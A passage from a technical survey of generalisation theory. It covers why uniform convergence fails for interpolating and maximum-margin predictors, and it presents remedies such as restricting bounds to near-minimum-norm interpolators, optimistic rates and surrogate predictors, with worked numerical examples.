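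On the original sample, this classifier's signal contribution is $-0.58$ and its noise contribution is 1.15. Its margin on every original example is therefore about 0.58, and its training error is zero. On new data from the original distribution, the memorised noise no longer helps. The output averages $-0.58$ with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the classifier misclassifies all but about three in 10 million new examples.

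This pair has a training error of 0 and a test error of nearly 1, which is what a one-sided bound is meant to exclude. The class must contain such a classifier for nearly every sample. If $S$ is drawn from the original distribution, the flipped sample has the opposite distribution. The class is useful for that distribution, so it contains the classifier learned from the flipped sample with probability at least $1-\delta$. Some member of the class therefore has a one-sided gap of almost 1 on $S$ with at least that probability, up to a tiny correction. As long as $\delta$ is somewhat below one half, a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ must then be close to 1.

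The argument also works for classifiers whose margin is only close to the maximum. Reversing the signal changes each output by twice the signal weight, about 1.15, so a classifier with a margin close to 1.73 on the flipped sample keeps a margin of about 0.58 on the original one. In general, the flipped classifier fits the original sample if $\gamma_{\max}>2a$, which simplifies to $\kappa<1$, the upper threshold. This condition also explains why, as noted earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter's proof breaks down if the noise variance in their example is $3/d$ instead of $32/d$. The change raises $\kappa$ from $1/8$ to $4/3$.

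Their original example behaves the same way. If we reverse the signal weights in the version with a million noise coordinates, the outputs on the training set fall from about 36 to 28 and are all still correct, but the outputs on new data change from 4 ± 1 to −4 ± 1.

Like the two-sided failure, this one eventually ends with more data if the distribution stays fixed. With $d=100{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=0.02$, the test error of the maximum-margin classifier is about 5.7% with 100 examples, 0.02% with 500 and three in 10 million with 1,000. In all three cases the one-sided bound is at least about 0.94. The argument stops working near 2,000 examples, where $\kappa$ reaches 1. Nearly all of the improvement in test error therefore happens at sample sizes where uniform convergence gives no useful bound.

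### Why nearly the maximum margin is enough

The classifiers trained on the original and flipped samples both have zero error on $S$, but their margins on $S$ differ, at 1.73 and 0.58 respectively. Glasgow and colleagues base a generalisation theorem on this difference. For any fixed $\kappa$ above the lower threshold, there is a small $\varepsilon$ such that, if $d/n$ is large enough, with high probability every classifier whose margin is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma_{\max}$ has very low test error.

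A classifier that uses only the noise can reach a margin of at most $1/\sqrt\kappa$, which is a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+\kappa}$ of the maximum margin, or 82% when $\kappa=0.5$. Any classifier with a larger margin must therefore have a positive signal weight, and the minimum weight grows as the margin approaches the maximum.

The next table gives the worst case for each margin in the example, calculated from $a+b/\sqrt\kappa$ with the noise vectors treated as exactly perpendicular.

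| Training margin, as a share of the maximum | Lowest possible signal weight | Highest possible test error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 | 0.00003% |
| 99% | 0.46 | 0.014% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 0.16 | 12% |
| 82% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | −0.42 | 99.94% |
| 33% | −0.58 | 99.99997% |

A moderately large margin doesn't determine whether the signal weight is positive, so a classifier with half the maximum margin can separate the training data by 0.87 and still be wrong on almost every new example. Other classifiers with the same margin generalise well. The classifier that uses only the signal has a margin of 1, or 58% of the maximum, and makes no errors.

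The margin needed to guarantee a positive signal weight depends on $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ exceeds 3, half the maximum margin is enough, because a classifier that uses only the noise reaches less than half. But for every $\kappa$ below 1, where uniform convergence fails, such a classifier reaches more than 70% of the maximum, so the guarantee requires a margin even closer to the maximum.

Later work has used looser versions of the same condition. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) calls an algorithm approximately margin-maximising with factor $M$ if, on every linearly separable dataset, it fits all examples with a margin of 1 using weights at most $M$ times as long as those of the maximum-margin linear classifier. It derives guarantees for all such algorithms. A linear classifier that meets this condition has at least $1/M$ of the maximum margin.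 In the linear problem above, this guarantees a positive signal weight only if $\kappa>M^2-1$, so a larger $M$ requires a stronger signal.

### Why classical margin bounds miss this

Classical margin bounds also reward large margins, but they do so gradually. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, trace these bounds back to a 1999 result by Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor and prove a version that nobody can improve by more than a constant factor. If every training example has margin greater than $\gamma$ and all inputs have length at most 1, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

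$$L(h)\le c\left(\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2n)}{\gamma^2n}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for a constant $c$. It holds for all unit weight vectors and all margins from $n^{-1/2}$ to 1. For inputs of length up to $R$, the margin has to be divided by $R$.

In the worked example the inputs have length about 45, most of it due to noise. Rescaling reduces the maximum margin from 1.73 to 0.039, only slightly above the smallest margin that the theorem covers, $n^{-1/2}\approx0.032$. Then $\gamma^2n$ is about 1.5, and the first term is about 0.94 before multiplication by $c$. For large $n$, $\gamma^2n$ is close to $1+\kappa$, so below the upper threshold this term lies between about 0.85 and 1. More data doesn't reduce it if $\kappa$ stays the same.

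This bound is tight for some distributions. Larsen and Schalburg quote a matching lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues (2020), who construct, for each margin in nearly the same range, a distribution on which some classifier does about as badly as the bound allows. This result does not rule out a better margin bound tailored to the linear problem.

Glasgow and colleagues rule this out for polynomial margin bounds, which limit the test error by $G/\gamma^p$ for some power $p$ and a factor $G$ that is the same for every classifier in the class. The class must again be useful for both distributions, so it contains the classifier trained on the flipped sample. That classifier has a margin of 0.58 and a test error of nearly 1, so $G$ must be at least about $0.58^p$. For the maximum-margin classifier, the bound is then at least

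$$\left(\frac{0.58}{1.73}\right)^p\approx\left(\frac13\right)^p.$$

This is 1/3 for $p=1$ and 1/9 for $p=2$, although the true test error is three in 10 million. For general $\kappa$ the ratio is $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$. A bound over all linear classifiers must also cover the classifier in the table that has half the maximum margin and 99.94% test error, which raises these values to about 1/2 and 1/4.

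When the margin triples, a polynomial bound can fall only by a factor of $3^p$, but in this problem tripling the margin from 0.58 to 1.73 reduces the test error from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The theorem about near-maximum margins accounts for this drop because it compares a classifier's margin with the largest one available on the same sample.

### The XOR problem

Glasgow and colleagues prove similar results for a neural network on a problem that no linear classifier can solve. Each input is Gaussian noise plus $\mu_1$, $-\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ or $-\mu_2$, chosen at random, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The label is $+1$ for inputs built from $\pm\mu_1$ and $-1$ for those built from $\pm\mu_2$. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, rotated by 45 degrees. The opposite distribution swaps the labels, again without changing the inputs.

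The network has one hidden layer. Training changes only that layer's incoming weights, and the output weights stay fixed, half positive and half negative. The activation function is $\max(0,z)^h$ with $1 \le h < 2$, which is the ordinary ReLU when $h=1$.

Such a network can achieve a large margin in two ways. It can assign a quarter of its hidden units to each of the four clusters, with each unit combining the direction of its cluster and the noise of the examples in it. Or it can ignore the clusters and use half the units to memorise the noise of the positive examples and half to memorise that of the negative ones. If the output is the average over the units and their mean squared length is 1, the margins are about

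$$\frac14\Big(1+\frac4\kappa\Big)^{h/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac12\Big(\frac2\kappa\Big)^{h/2}.$$

Memorisation's advantage is that half the units respond to each example, instead of a quarter. The cluster units respond more strongly, and strong responses count for more when the power $h$ is higher. The two margins are equal at the lower threshold, $\kappa=2^{1+2/h}-4$. Below it, a network that has learned nothing about the clusters has the larger margin, so maximising the margin doesn't lead to generalisation.

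The upper threshold is 4 for every $h$. Below this threshold, a network trained on the swapped distribution can still fit the original sample, because the memorised noise outweighs the misleading signal on each training example. Only the misleading signal remains on new examples, so the one-sided gap is again close to 1.

For $h=1.5$, uniform convergence therefore fails despite generalisation for $\kappa$ between about 1.04 and 4. At $\kappa=2$ the two margins are 0.57 and 0.50. A network that only memorises reaches 88% of the larger margin but does no better than guessing on new data. The network problem shows the same contrast between a nearly maximal margin and a merely large one as the linear problem, even though the network has to learn a nonlinear rule.

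### Is the two-distribution requirement fair?

Ordinary proofs already satisfy the requirement. A class of weight vectors with length at most $B$ contains $-w$ whenever it contains $w$, and it is symmetric between the two directions along the signal line. Any such class that is useful for one distribution is also useful for the other, so the requirement excludes very few of the classes that researchers actually use.

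The classifiers trained on the original and the flipped sample disagree on almost every new input, so a single fresh labelled example would nearly always supply the missing information about which one is right. Both classifiers fit all 1,000 original examples, so training error can't distinguish them. It seems reasonable to expect an explanation of learning to account for how the algorithm picks the correct one.

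The one-sided result relies on a second distribution, an extra assumption that the two-sided theorem does not need. Uniform convergence has always allowed the class to depend on the distribution, so someone with a good prior reason to know the direction of the signal may reject this assumption. But knowing the direction is not enough for a small bound. The class of all linear classifiers with a positive signal weight still contains some whose signal weight is almost zero. These fit the training data through noise alone and have a test error of nearly 50%. To exclude them, we would have to prove that the algorithm gives the signal a substantial weight, and that proof would already contain most of what is needed to bound the algorithm's test error directly.

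The classifiers with nearly the maximum margin on the training sample $S$ form a class that depends on $S$. On a typical sample, every classifier in this class generalises, and the class doesn't include the classifier trained on the flipped sample. This guarantee doesn't conflict with the failure theorem, which concerns classes fixed before anyone sees the sample.

### Where the theorems apply

In both problems, the number of dimensions must be at least a large enough constant times the number of examples. The proofs rely on the noise vectors being nearly perpendicular, which lets the classifier memorise each one without disturbing the others. Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment with concentric spheres had 1,000 dimensions and up to 65,536 examples, which is well outside this range, so the one-sided results do not apply to that network.

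They also provide no example for plain ReLU activations. At $h=1$ the lower threshold in the XOR problem rises to 4 and meets the upper one, so there is no value of $\kappa$ for which the theorems show both generalisation and a failure of uniform convergence. This result covers only one problem and one way of measuring the weights, and ReLU networks may behave differently under others.

The theorems apply to any algorithm that finds nearly the maximum margin. One gradient step does this in the linear problem, but training a network may not. Lyu and Li showed that, for a broad family of networks and the usual classification losses, an idealised form of gradient descent converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) later found that in many cases this point is not even a local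 optimum of the margin-maximisation problem. A trained network may therefore end up with a margin well short of the maximum, and the theorems would then not apply to it.

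## Uniform convergence over zero-error predictors only

The guarantee for classifiers with nearly the maximum margin covers a set of classifiers that depends on the training sample. Two years earlier, Zhou and colleagues had used a simpler sample-dependent set, containing only the predictors that fit the sample exactly. They studied linear regression rather than classification, with real-valued labels that contain random noise. The loss is the squared difference between output and label.

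Each label is $y=w^*\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector and the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs are Gaussian too. The test error of a weight vector $w$ is

$$L(w)=\mathbb E\,(y-w\cdot x)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb E\,\big((w-w^*)\cdot x\big)^2,$$

so no predictor can get below $\sigma^2$. As in classification with noisy labels, an interpolator's generalisation gap equals its test error and so cannot shrink to zero. To prove consistency, a bound on this gap must approach exactly $\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows. Squared errors have no upper limit, so a sensible yardstick for a vacuous bound is the test error of the predictor that always outputs 0.

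### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts almost as well as $w^*$ even though it has fitted all the label noise. They called this benign overfitting. (It is the benign interpolation of Sterkenburg and colleagues, who avoid the word "overfitting" because it already implies bad predictions.)

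For an interpolator to fit label noise and still predict well, the inputs must have far more directions of low variance than there are training examples. The interpolator can then fit the noise with its weights in these directions, which hardly affect its predictions on new inputs.

More precisely, suppose that $k$ directions have high variance and the others have variances $v_1,v_2,\dots$. The effective rank of the others is $R=(\sum v_i)^2/\sum v_i^2$, which equals their number if all the variances are the same and is smaller if a few dominate. When $k$ is chosen suitably, fitting the noise raises the test error by about

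$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac kn+\frac nR\Big),$$

up to constant factors. Benign overfitting therefore needs $k$ to be much smaller than $n$, and $R$ much larger. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with $n$, or the interpolator distorts the signal.

These requirements are hard to meet together, since the variances must fall slowly and still have a small sum. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, only a narrow range of decay rates works. If the $k$-th variance is $k^{-a}\ln^{-b}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only for $a=1$ and $b>1$. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than $n$. The variances can then fall very quickly, provided that the same small variance is added in every direction.

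Bartlett and colleagues analysed the formula for this one predictor directly, and most related work did the same. Zhou and colleagues quote Mikhail Belkin as saying in a July 2019 talk that there were no uniform bounds with constants tight enough to explain interpolation, "and no reason they should exist".

### Signal and junk features

Zhou and colleagues tested this view on a regression problem that resembles Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. Each input has $K$ signal coordinates with variance 1 and $d$ junk coordinates with variance $\lambda/d$. The label depends only on the signal coordinates and noise. The theorems let $d$ go to infinity for each fixed $n$, and then let $n$ grow with $\lambda/n$ tending to zero.

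The junk part of each input has squared length close to $\lambda$, and the junk parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. The interpolator can therefore use them to memorise one example at a time. If the signal weights $w_S$ leave an error $r_i$ on example $i$, the shortest junk weights that remove all these errors have squared length $\sum r_i^2/\lambda$. The minimum-norm interpolator thus chooses $w_S$ to minimise

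$$\|w_S\|^2+\frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-w_S\cdot x_{S,i}\big)^2,$$

where $x_{S,i}$ is the signal part of example $i$. This is ridge regression, the standard method of least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights, here with penalty strength $\lambda$. Ridge regression on $K$ coordinates is consistent if $\lambda/n$ tends to zero. The junk weights make almost no difference on new inputs, where their output has a variance of only about $\sigma^2n/d$.

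When $n=10{,}000$, $K=10$, $d=100$ million, $\lambda=100$, $\sigma^2=1$ and the true weight vector has length 1, the minimum-norm interpolator has a test error of about 1.001. The best possible predictor has a test error of 1, and the predictor that always outputs 0 has a test error of 2. The interpolator's squared length is about 101, of which about 100 comes from memorised noise. In general, memorised noise adds about $\sigma^2n/\lambda$ to the squared length, and this grows without limit.

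### The gap over a norm ball

The obvious class for this problem is the norm ball, which contains all weight vectors no longer than the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat w$. Zhou and colleagues proved that the largest two-sided gap in this ball tends to infinity, even though $\hat w$ is consistent.

The proof compares the true variances and covariances of the input coordinates with those in the sample. In the worst direction, the two differ by an amount of order $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. For a weight vector $w$ that differs from $w^*$ along this direction, the gap between training and test error is proportional to that amount times the squared length of $w - w^*$. Since the ball allows a squared length of about $\sigma^2n/\lambda$, the gap grows like $\sigma^2\sqrt{n/\lambda}$.

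To construct such a predictor in the example, we add a false signal weight of 6.4 to $w^*$ in some signal direction and use junk weights with a total length of 6.4 to counteract it on the training set. The junk weights can cancel a tenth of the false signal there, but none of it on new data. The training error is then about 34 and the test error about 42. The gap is about 8, while the predictor that always outputs 0 has a test error of only 2.

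The test error exceeds the training error here, so this predictor also violates a one-sided bound. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that the one-sided gap diverges, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) proved it in a footnote to an appendix of *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Their proof uses the same combination of a false signal and junk weights that counteract it, and shows that the one-sided gap is also at least of order $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$.

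The result requires at least one signal coordinate, $\lambda/n$ tending to zero, and $d$ going to infinity before $n$ does. The first condition is necessary because, without signal coordinates, a predictor cannot include a false signal, and every predictor in the ball has a test error of $\sigma^2$ in the limit. The theorem covers only the norm ball, and it cannot extend to every class because a consistent algorithm always has some class with a good one-sided bound.

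### The smallest class

Zhou and colleagues then considered the smallest possible class, which contains only the predictors the algorithm outputs on typical samples. They proved that every two-sided bound over this class is at least $3\sigma^2$ in the limit, for any $\delta$ below 1/2.

The proof adapts Nagarajan and Kolter's bad dataset by reversing the signs of all the junk coordinates and keeping everything else the same. The new sample has the same distribution as the original. The algorithm learns the same signal weights from it, but the junk weights have the opposite sign. On the original sample, these junk weights double each error $r_i$ instead of removing it, so the average squared error is about $4\sigma^2$. The test error is still about $\sigma^2$, which leaves a gap of about $3\sigma^2$.

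This applies to any consistent interpolation algorithm whose signal weights stay the same when the junk changes sign. Two examples are minimising the sum of the absolute values of the weights and minimising the sum of their absolute distances from the true weights $w^*$. The two-sided bound therefore fails even when the algorithm uses $w^*$.

The failure is milder than in classification, where the bound was close to its maximum. A bound of $3\sigma^2$ would still be lower than the error of the predictor that always outputs 0 if the signal were strong enough ($\|w^*\|^2 > 2\sigma^2$). The theorem shows that such bounds cannot prove consistency, but not that they are all vacuous.

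### Keeping only the interpolators

In both failures, the predictor that causes the problem has a large training error (34 in the norm ball and $4\sigma^2$ in the smallest class), while the learned predictor has zero training error. One approach is to bound a simpler, denoised predictor in place of the learned one. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the learned predictor and removed from the norm ball every weight vector that does not fit the sample exactly.

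Let the remaining vectors have length at most $\alpha$ times the minimum, with $\alpha\ge1$. Their main theorem gives the exact limit of the worst test error:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\lim_{d\to\infty}\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|w\|\le\alpha\|\hat w\|,\;L_S(w)=0}L(w)\Big]=\alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

A geometric argument explains the result. Any other interpolator is $\hat w$ plus a vector $z$ perpendicular to all the training inputs, and therefore to $\hat w$, so the interpolator's squared length is $\|\hat w\|^2 + \|z\|^2$. If the interpolator lies in the ball, $\|z\|^2$ is therefore at most $(\alpha^2-1)\|\hat w\|^2$.

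A false signal in $z$ does the damage on new data, but the junk weights must now cancel it completely on the training set. For a false signal weight $c$, this takes junk weights of squared length about $c^2n/\lambda$. Only a fraction $\lambda/n$ of the squared length of $z$ can therefore go into the signal. The test error rises by at most about

$$\frac\lambda n\,(\alpha^2-1)\,\frac{\sigma^2n}{\lambda}=(\alpha^2-1)\sigma^2.$$

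The two factors of $n/\lambda$ cancel, and adding the original $\sigma^2$ gives $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. In the full proof, the worst case is found by maximising a quadratic function under one quadratic constraint, a problem that reduces exactly to optimising over a single number.

For $\alpha=1.1$ the limit is $1.21\sigma^2$, so an interpolator 10% longer than necessary has a test error at most 21% above the optimum. In the case with 10,000 examples, the ball's squared radius rises from about 101 to 122. A hundredth of the extra 21 can go into the signal, which adds 0.21 to the test error, and interaction with the small errors in $\hat w$ can add another 0.03. At $\alpha\approx1.41$ the limit reaches 2, and the guaranteed error is no better than that of always predicting 0.

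Neither a small norm nor zero training error is enough by itself. The norm ball contains short vectors with very large gaps between training and test error, and interpolators of unlimited length can have any test error above the optimum. The theorem also covers solutions near the minimum-norm one, which earlier analyses of the exact minimum could not. This is useful because training rarely finds the exact minimum-norm solution outside linear regression.

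At $\alpha=1$ the class contains only $\hat w$, and the theorem merely restates that $\hat w$ is consistent. Worse, the geometric argument starts from the test error of $\hat w$, which is what a bound was supposed to establish. Zhou and colleagues avoid this circularity by starting from a different vector, the interpolator with the lowest possible test error. Nobody could compute it without knowing the distribution, but its expected test error has a simple formula. With $p$ coordinates in total it is

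$$\frac{p-1}{p-1-n}\,\sigma^2,$$

which is close to $\sigma^2$ if $p$ is much larger than $n$. In the example, the squared length of this best interpolator exceeds that of $\hat w$ by only about 0.11. Every interpolator no longer than the best one then has a test error of at most about 1.005. As $\hat w$ is among them, this shows that it predicts well without analysing it separately.

The formula also implies that, with twice as many coordinates as examples, even the best interpolator has about twice the optimal test error. If $p$ grows only in proportion to $n$, no interpolation method can be consistent, although methods that do not interpolate sometimes are.

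### A class that depends on the sample

One objection is that the set of interpolators changes with the training sample, whereas uniform convergence in the strict sense requires a class fixed in advance. Without some restriction, a bound over a sample-dependent class explains nothing, because we could choose the class that contains only the learned predictor, and the "uniform" bound would then be the generalisation gap.

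Zhou and colleagues reply that learning theory has always used this particular restriction in the realisable case, where some member of the class makes no errors. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which introduced PAC learning, relied on it, and standard textbooks begin with it. For a finite class of classifiers, the argument is even shorter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. A fixed classifier with test error above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ training examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier in $\mathcal H$ with zero training error satisfies

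$$L(h)\le\frac{\ln(|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 classifiers, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this gives about 0.01, while the two-sided bound gives 0.07.

The class $\mathcal H$ in this argument is fixed, and the sample determines which of its members the guarantee covers only through their training error. The same is true of the interpolators in a norm ball, at least if we replace the radius $\alpha\|\hat w\|$ by a fixed number, which is possible because $\|\hat w\|$ varies little between samples. The guarantee is then that, with high probability, every vector in the ball that interpolates the sample also predicts well. The objection is therefore a weak reason to deny that this is a legitimate explanation. It does show that the positive result does not contradict the negative ones, because Nagarajan and Kolter's definition requires the bound to hold for predictors with any training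 error.

### Why the constant must be exactly one

Bounds of this general kind existed before 2020. In 2010, Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari proved an optimistic rate for a wide range of problems, meaning a bound on the gap that tightens as the training error falls. For interpolators, it bounds the test error by a constant times $\mathcal R^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class.

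In classical problems $\mathcal R^2$ shrinks like $1/n$, so a large constant only means that the bound needs more data to become useful. Here $\mathcal R^2$ does not shrink, because the norm needed to fit the noise grows with $n$. In the junk-features problem, $\mathcal R^2$ approaches $\sigma^2$ if $\lambda$ also grows. With a constant of 2, the bound would then stay near $2\sigma^2$ however much data there is, so only a constant of exactly 1 can prove consistency.

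The factor in the 2010 bound was $200{,}000\ln^3n$, which is about 156 million for 10,000 examples, so Belkin was right about the bounds available in 2019. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the large factor came from an indirect proof. They conjectured that the correct bound for interpolators of length at most $B$ is $B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2/n$ plus a vanishing term.

### Gaussian inputs in general

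Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved this conjecture for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, whatever the variances of the coordinates. Their theorem also covers classes other than norm balls. It uses the Gaussian width of a class $\mathcal W$ of weight vectors,

$$W=\mathbb E_x\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}|w\cdot x|,$$

which is the largest output that some member of the class can produce on a single random input, on average. With high probability, every interpolator in $\mathcal W$ has a test error of at most about $W^2/n$. For a ball of radius $B$, the width is at most $B\sqrt{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}$, which gives the conjectured bound.

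The proof uses Gordon's comparison theorem for Gaussian processes to replace the random matrix of training inputs with two random vectors. A weight vector can then fit the sample only if $\sqrt{n\,L(w)}$ is at most about the size of its output on one random input. A predictor with a large test error can therefore fit the data only if this output is unusually large, and the Gaussian width limits how large it can be.

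The theorem lets us treat a few high-variance directions separately, so that only the low-variance ones count towards the width. If we ignore the correction terms, the squared length of about 101 and the total junk variance of 100 in the junk-features example give a bound of $101\times100/10{,}000\approx1.01$, very close to the true test error of 1.001. With the constants that Koehler and colleagues prove and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem applies only from about 100,000 examples.

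A second theorem bounds the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator. Together, the two theorems recover a slightly more general form of Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting. Uniform bounds can therefore explain why interpolators generalise in Gaussian linear regression.

Koehler and colleagues also applied the theorem to basis pursuit, which picks the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights. They proved that basis pursuit is consistent for a version of the junk-features problem, but the number of junk coordinates must grow faster than exponentially in $n$. With $n = 100$ examples, $e^n$ is about $10^{43}$.

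They saw no reason why the bound for Euclidean balls should fail for other distributions, but their proof depends on Gaussian inputs. Caution seems justified for other norms, since *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is benign can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs, even for basis pursuit.

### Predictors that almost fit

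In practice, training often stops before the fit is exact. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extended the theorem to any training error. For Gaussian linear regression and up to lower-order terms, every $w$ in the class satisfies

$$L(w)\le\Big(\sqrt{L_S(w)}+\mathcal R\Big)^2.$$

This reduces the factor of $200{,}000\ln^3n$ to exactly 1. It also removes the rest of the objection about sample-dependent classes, since the inequality holds for an entire fixed class.

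The inequality is consistent with the failure over the norm ball. Over that ball $\mathcal R$ is about 1, so a predictor with a training error of 34 can have a test error of up to about 47, and the constructed predictor had a test error of 42. The allowed gap between training and test error shrinks with the training error, so the guarantee is tight for predictors whose training error is small.

A stronger version adjusts $\mathcal R$ to the length of each predictor, which keeps the bound tight for predictors ranging from one that memorises the noise to one that ignores it. If we multiply the junk weights of the minimum-norm interpolator by a number $t$ between 0 and 1, the square root of the training error becomes about $(1-t)\sigma$, and the complexity needed for the junk weights falls to about $t\sigma$. Their sum is $\sigma$ for every $t$, so the bound stays at $\sigma^2$, which is the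 correct value. *Optimistic Rates* uses the same inequality to derive guarantees for ridge regression and for the LASSO, which penalises the sum of absolute weights.

### Random features

The junk-features model barely resembles a neural network. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) studies a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so training changes only the output weights. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the labels are a linear function of the input, with or without noise.

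They derived formulas for the limit in which the numbers of examples, hidden units and input dimensions grow in proportion. The table shows how three quantities depend on $n$ in this limit for very wide networks, where $n$ is the number of examples relative to the input dimension. The ball's squared radius is 1.5 times the smallest squared length needed to fit the data.

| Quantity | Labels without noise | Labels with noise, after subtracting the noise variance |
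|---|---|---|
| Largest one-sided gap in the norm ball | falls as $n^{-1/2}$ | grows as $n^{1/2}$ |
| Largest test error among interpolators in the ball | falls as $n^{-1}$ | stays constant |
| Test error of the minimum-norm interpolator | falls as $n^{-2}$ | falls as $n^{-1}$ |

With noisy labels, the bound over the whole ball diverges, much as in the junk-features problem. Restricting the bound to interpolators makes it finite, but it stays a constant amount above the noise variance, while the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches the optimum. Without noise, the test error and both bounds go to zero at different rates. Quadrupling the data divides the test error by 16, the restricted bound by 4 and the unrestricted bound by 2.

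Koehler and colleagues point out that the constant excess is expected, because the ball is larger than necessary by a fixed factor. In the junk-features problem, the same increase in squared radius would give a limit of $1.5\sigma^2$. The excess might disappear for balls that shrink towards the minimum radius, but Yang and colleagues did not study this case. Shrinking the balls would not obviously fix the slower rate without noise. Their theorem also assumes two technical properties of random matrices that they believe but do not prove, and they obtained the rates in the table from numerical evaluations of the formulas.

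### From regression to classification

Zero training error is a much weaker condition in classification than in regression, because a classifier only needs the right sign on each example, while an interpolator in regression must match $n$ real numbers exactly. In the linear problem of Glasgow and colleagues, restricting the norm ball to classifiers with zero training error does not exclude the classifier trained on the flipped sample. That classifier has the same norm as the one trained on the original sample but fails on new data.

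Requiring a margin of at least 1 on every training example is a closer counterpart to an exact fit. Among weight vectors that meet this requirement, those of length at most $\alpha$ times the minimum are the ones that have at least $1/\alpha$ of the maximum margin after rescaling to length 1. The theorem about nearly maximum margins therefore corresponds to the one about interpolators of nearly minimum norm. For $\alpha=1.1$, the classifiers have at least 91% of the maximum margin, and the worst of them has a test error of about 9% in the worked example for that linear problem.

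In *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022), Zhou, Koehler, Sur, Sutherland and Srebro later made this connection by extending the bounds for Gaussian inputs to other losses, including the squared hinge loss, which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and grows quadratically below that. Ebtekar and colleagues list this paper and the one on random features among the positive signs for uniform convergence, but they consider it still unclear whether such explanations apply to practical neural networks. The extension covers linear predictors. For deep networks, nobody has yet identified a complexity measure that could replace the norm and give an equally precise constant.

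## Bounding a simpler stand-in for the learned predictor

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) applies uniform convergence to a surrogate, a simpler predictor that replaces the learned one, and uses other methods to control how much the two differ. The surrogate may depend on the training set and on the unknown distribution, because it appears only in the proof and nobody has to compute it. Restricting a bound to interpolators, by contrast, keeps the learned predictor and excludes most other predictors.

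### Three terms

Let $g$ be the surrogate for the learned predictor $h_S$. Adding and subtracting the errors of $g$ splits the expected generalisation gap into three parts:

$$\mathbb E[L(h_S)-L_S(h_S)]=\mathbb E[L(h_S)-L(g)]+\mathbb E[L(g)-L_S(g)]+\mathbb E[L_S(g)-L_S(h_S)].$$

If $h_S$ has zero training error, the left-hand side is its expected test error. The last term is then the surrogate's training error, so a surrogate that no longer fits the data makes the bound larger. The first term is the extra test error of $h_S$ compared with the surrogate, which includes any harm from memorisation. Only the middle term involves uniform convergence. For a loss between 0 and 1, it is at most the largest gap over a fixed class, averaged over samples, plus the probability that the surrogate falls outside that class.

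One surrogate for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, trained on 1,000 examples with ten signal coordinates and a million noise coordinates, is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This surrogate makes no errors on training or new data, so the last term is zero and the first is the original classifier's test error of 0.004%. Parameter counting over the ten signal coordinates bounds the middle term by roughly 0.1, so the total is also about 0.1.

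Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this modified classifier and concluded that its bound cannot be extended to the original. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of extension. For any sample $T$,

$$|L(h_S)-L_T(h_S)|\le|L(h_S)-L(g)|+|L(g)-L_T(g)|+|L_T(g)-L_T(h_S)|.$$

If $T$ is the bad dataset, the left-hand side is close to 1. The surrogate classifies all of $T$ correctly and $h_S$ misclassifies all of it, so the last term on the right equals 1. A bound that limits this term for every pair of sample and hypothesis must therefore be nearly vacuous. Negrea and colleagues need the term only for $T=S$, where it is zero. Nagarajan and Kolter's conclusion is correct for extensions that are themselves uniform, though they state it more broadly. In an appendix, they prove that one family of PAC-Bayesian bounds, in which the difference terms must be bounded for all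 pairs, cannot fall below about 0.22 in this example.

### Uniform convergence for problems that grow

A Glivenko–Cantelli class is usually defined as one whose largest two-sided gap tends to zero as $n$ grows, while the class and the distribution stay fixed. This definition does not fit the linear example, where the number of noise coordinates has to grow faster than $n$, so each sample size has its own input space, distribution and hypothesis class. If we fixed the number of dimensions, the class of linear classifiers would have finite VC dimension. It would then satisfy the definition despite the failure at smaller $n$, because the definition only concerns what happens when $n$ is far larger than the dimension.

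Negrea and colleagues therefore consider a sequence of problems. Problem number $p$ has its own distribution, a hypothesis class $\mathcal H_p$ and a sample size $n_p$. The sequence has the structural Glivenko–Cantelli property if

$$\lim_{p\to\infty}\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_p}|L(h)-L_S(h)|\Big]=0.$$

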